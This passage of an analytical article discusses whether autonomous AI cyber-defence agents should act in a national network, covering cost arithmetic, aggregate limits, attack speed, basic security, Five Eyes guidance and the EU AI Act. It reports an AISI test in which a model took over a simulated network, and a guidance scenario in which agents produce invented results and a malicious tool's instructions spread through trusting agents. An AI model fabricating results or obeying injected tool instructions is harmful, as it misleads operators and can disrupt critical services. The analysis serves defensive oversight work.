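Some practitioners think requiring proof is too strict. bulutmf points out that human analysts also get tired, miss signals and disagree about the same alert, so determinism was never the standard. bulutmf argues that models should be free to suggest explanations and plans, while the system around them restricts what they can carry out through fixed rules, limits on damage, rollback and records. The Computer Weekly opinion article *Assume autonomy* sets similar conditions: knowledge of each machine's role, tightly limited actions, quick reversal, and reasons people can understand.

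A simple calculation supports them. Suppose that acting on a wrong warning costs an organisation £2,000, because the block lasts only an hour. A correct warning prevents a £1 million intrusion at 2% of the organisations that receive it, so acting on one is worth £20,000 on average. If w is the probability that the warning is right, blocking is worthwhile when

20,000w > 2,000(1 − w),

which means when w is above about 9%. If the block stayed until somebody noticed it and cost £200,000, w would have to exceed 91%. Cheap, reversible actions therefore need much less evidence.

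But the calculation assumes that the block lapses after an hour. Someone has to verify this, because a rollback can fail if it depends on the thing that has broken, as happened with the CrowdStrike computers that couldn't receive their correction. The calculation also counts each organisation's loss separately. If 100 hospitals block the same laboratory during the same hour, the harm may be far more than 100 times £2,000.

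Limits that are safe for each organisation can also be unsafe in combination. If each organisation may isolate five servers an hour, 100 organisations may isolate 500. A national network therefore needs a national limit as well, perhaps on the number of hospitals that may have an important system offline at once. An attacker could provoke false alarms until that quota ran out, then attack somewhere the agents could no longer respond. To guard against this, the operator could reserve part of the quota for actions that a person approves.

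The two sides are closer than they appear, because engineers know how to verify most of the parts that bulutmf would build around a model. The sides differ over whether an organisation may start before anyone has verified those parts. A company testing a one-hour block on its own network probably can. The case for checking first is much stronger once many organisations accept the same warnings, because a failed limit then affects people who had no part in the decision.

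### The cost of waiting

Delay also does harm if attackers are getting faster. *Assume autonomy* argues that when software can find a flaw, exploit it and move through a network on its own, the time defenders spend on approval becomes the weakness. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. In December the NCSC published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

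Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, disputes the premise. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, published under the name MalwareTech, he argues that automated attacks are old and the fastest never needed AI. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled its number of victims every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. A language model is slow by comparison. Vendors who warn of "machine speed" usually mean the stage after a break-in, when a criminal searches one computer for passwords that open others. Criminals still do most of that work by hand, he says, and succeed often enough to have little reason to automate it. The times CrowdStrike reports for this stage had been falling for years before criminals could have used generative AI widely.

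Hutchins also cites an AISI test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, although the network was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders. He estimates that each success cost between $8,000 and $42,000. This part of his case is weaker now, because the model's results were still improving as AISI let it work for longer, developers have since released stronger models, and several models reached real companies' systems during tests that summer. In most of those incidents, though, the models got in by basic means such as exposed passwords, which fits his view that AI mainly speeds up familiar attacks.

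Hutchins's most useful point is that in many organisations the SOC detects the intruder, but other departments then spend hours or days deciding what to do. If that decision takes 30 minutes and an average intruder needs 29, even an AI analyst that answers within a millisecond can't stop the intruder in time. He recommends that ordinary software isolate a computer and lock the user's account as soon as it detects password theft, because such alerts are rarely false and an organisation can reconnect a computer but "can't un-ransom a network".

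Hutchins rejects AI agents for this job but still wants automated security decisions. His proposal meets several of Chismon's criteria, because it affects one computer and one account, does the same thing each time and is easy to reverse. It also needs verification, because if 100 organisations use the same product with the same rule, an update that makes the rule misclassify a common office program will disconnect staff at all of them.

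Organisations therefore lose a good deal by delaying simple, reversible responses within their own networks, which they can already use. They lose less by delaying a national network of agents that learn from each other's warnings, especially as people can pass on warnings in the meantime. Chismon agrees that organisations can't simply wait for defensive agents, and urges them to keep improving their security "the traditional way".

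### Whether basic security should come first

Many critics of Cyber Shield focus mainly on traditional security problems. Michael Jepson, who leads penetration testing at the security firm CybaVerse, told Computer Weekly that his team commonly finds weak passwords, poorly enforced multi-factor authentication and simple configuration mistakes. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked what would happen to a national scanner's findings if nobody had time to act on them.

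The NCSC says it received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and helped with 337 of them, 80 of which were nationally significant. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* reports that none of the uses of AI that the NCSC had observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or remote services.

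That last figure doesn't show that 88% of incidents were easy to prevent. The four categories cover most of the ways into a company, and an attack on a public application might use a flaw that nobody knew about.

Basic security and verification also compete less than the critics imply, because both start with an accurate inventory. An organisation that doesn't know which servers it has can't patch them or prove that isolating one will leave the others working. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio warned that agents built on poor data and old equipment could amplify existing weaknesses. An organisation that can't list its critical systems and what they depend on isn't ready to let another organisation's warning trigger changes to its network. Having that list would be a reasonable condition for joining Cyber Shield, and most of the work of making it would be useful even if the agents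 were never deployed.

### What official guidance and the law require

In May 2026 six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes countries, including the NCSC, jointly published the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which covers agents of every kind. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to critical systems. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. An uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person.

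The agencies illustrate the danger of connection with a scenario in which a small fault makes a group of agents hand unclear tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then fail and produce invented results, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, and the tool's instructions spread through agents that trust each other. No single component explains the failure, so the agencies recommend analysing the whole system rather than each part.

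They also call it "nearly impossible" to validate agents' security reliably with present evaluation methods, which miss important problems and only partly reflect real conditions. If agents had to be proven to behave well before they were connected, no network could open for the foreseeable future. The agencies instead recommend assuming that agents may behave unexpectedly and putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. A workable condition for connecting agents would therefore cover what they can do and how their actions combine, as in the example of the two hospitals.

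Some of their recommendations need care in a large network. They suggest that several agents approve moderate-risk actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. But the agents' agreement adds little if they all read the same logs or run on similar models.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's companion document, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, accepts autonomous actions that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible", but asks for human approval of high-impact ones. It advises organisations to test each tool in their own environment, with noisy data and malicious activity, rather than rely on a vendor's demonstration alone. NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* lists agencies from Canada, the UK, New Zealand and Australia as authors, but none from the US.

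Cyber Shield's goal of making significant changes in real time goes well beyond this advice, though its first stages could stay within it. The advice also leaves each organisation to define "low-risk", so organisations in a connected network could judge the same action differently. techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* asks government and regulators to develop criteria, with industry, for when decisions supported by AI need extra safeguards.

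EU law leaves a similar gap. The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water or electricity. Suppliers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Under Recital 55, components meant solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, whereas a system that monitors water pressure may. Cybersecurity components could still be high-risk on other grounds, and other parts of the Act could still apply to them. A recital also guides how a law is interpreted but does not create rules.

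The distinction makes sense for a tool that only raises alerts, since a person decides what to do about each one, but less sense for an agent that can disconnect the computer controlling a pump. Even if the agent exists solely for cybersecurity, a wrong decision could cut off the water supply, just as a faulty pressure monitor could.
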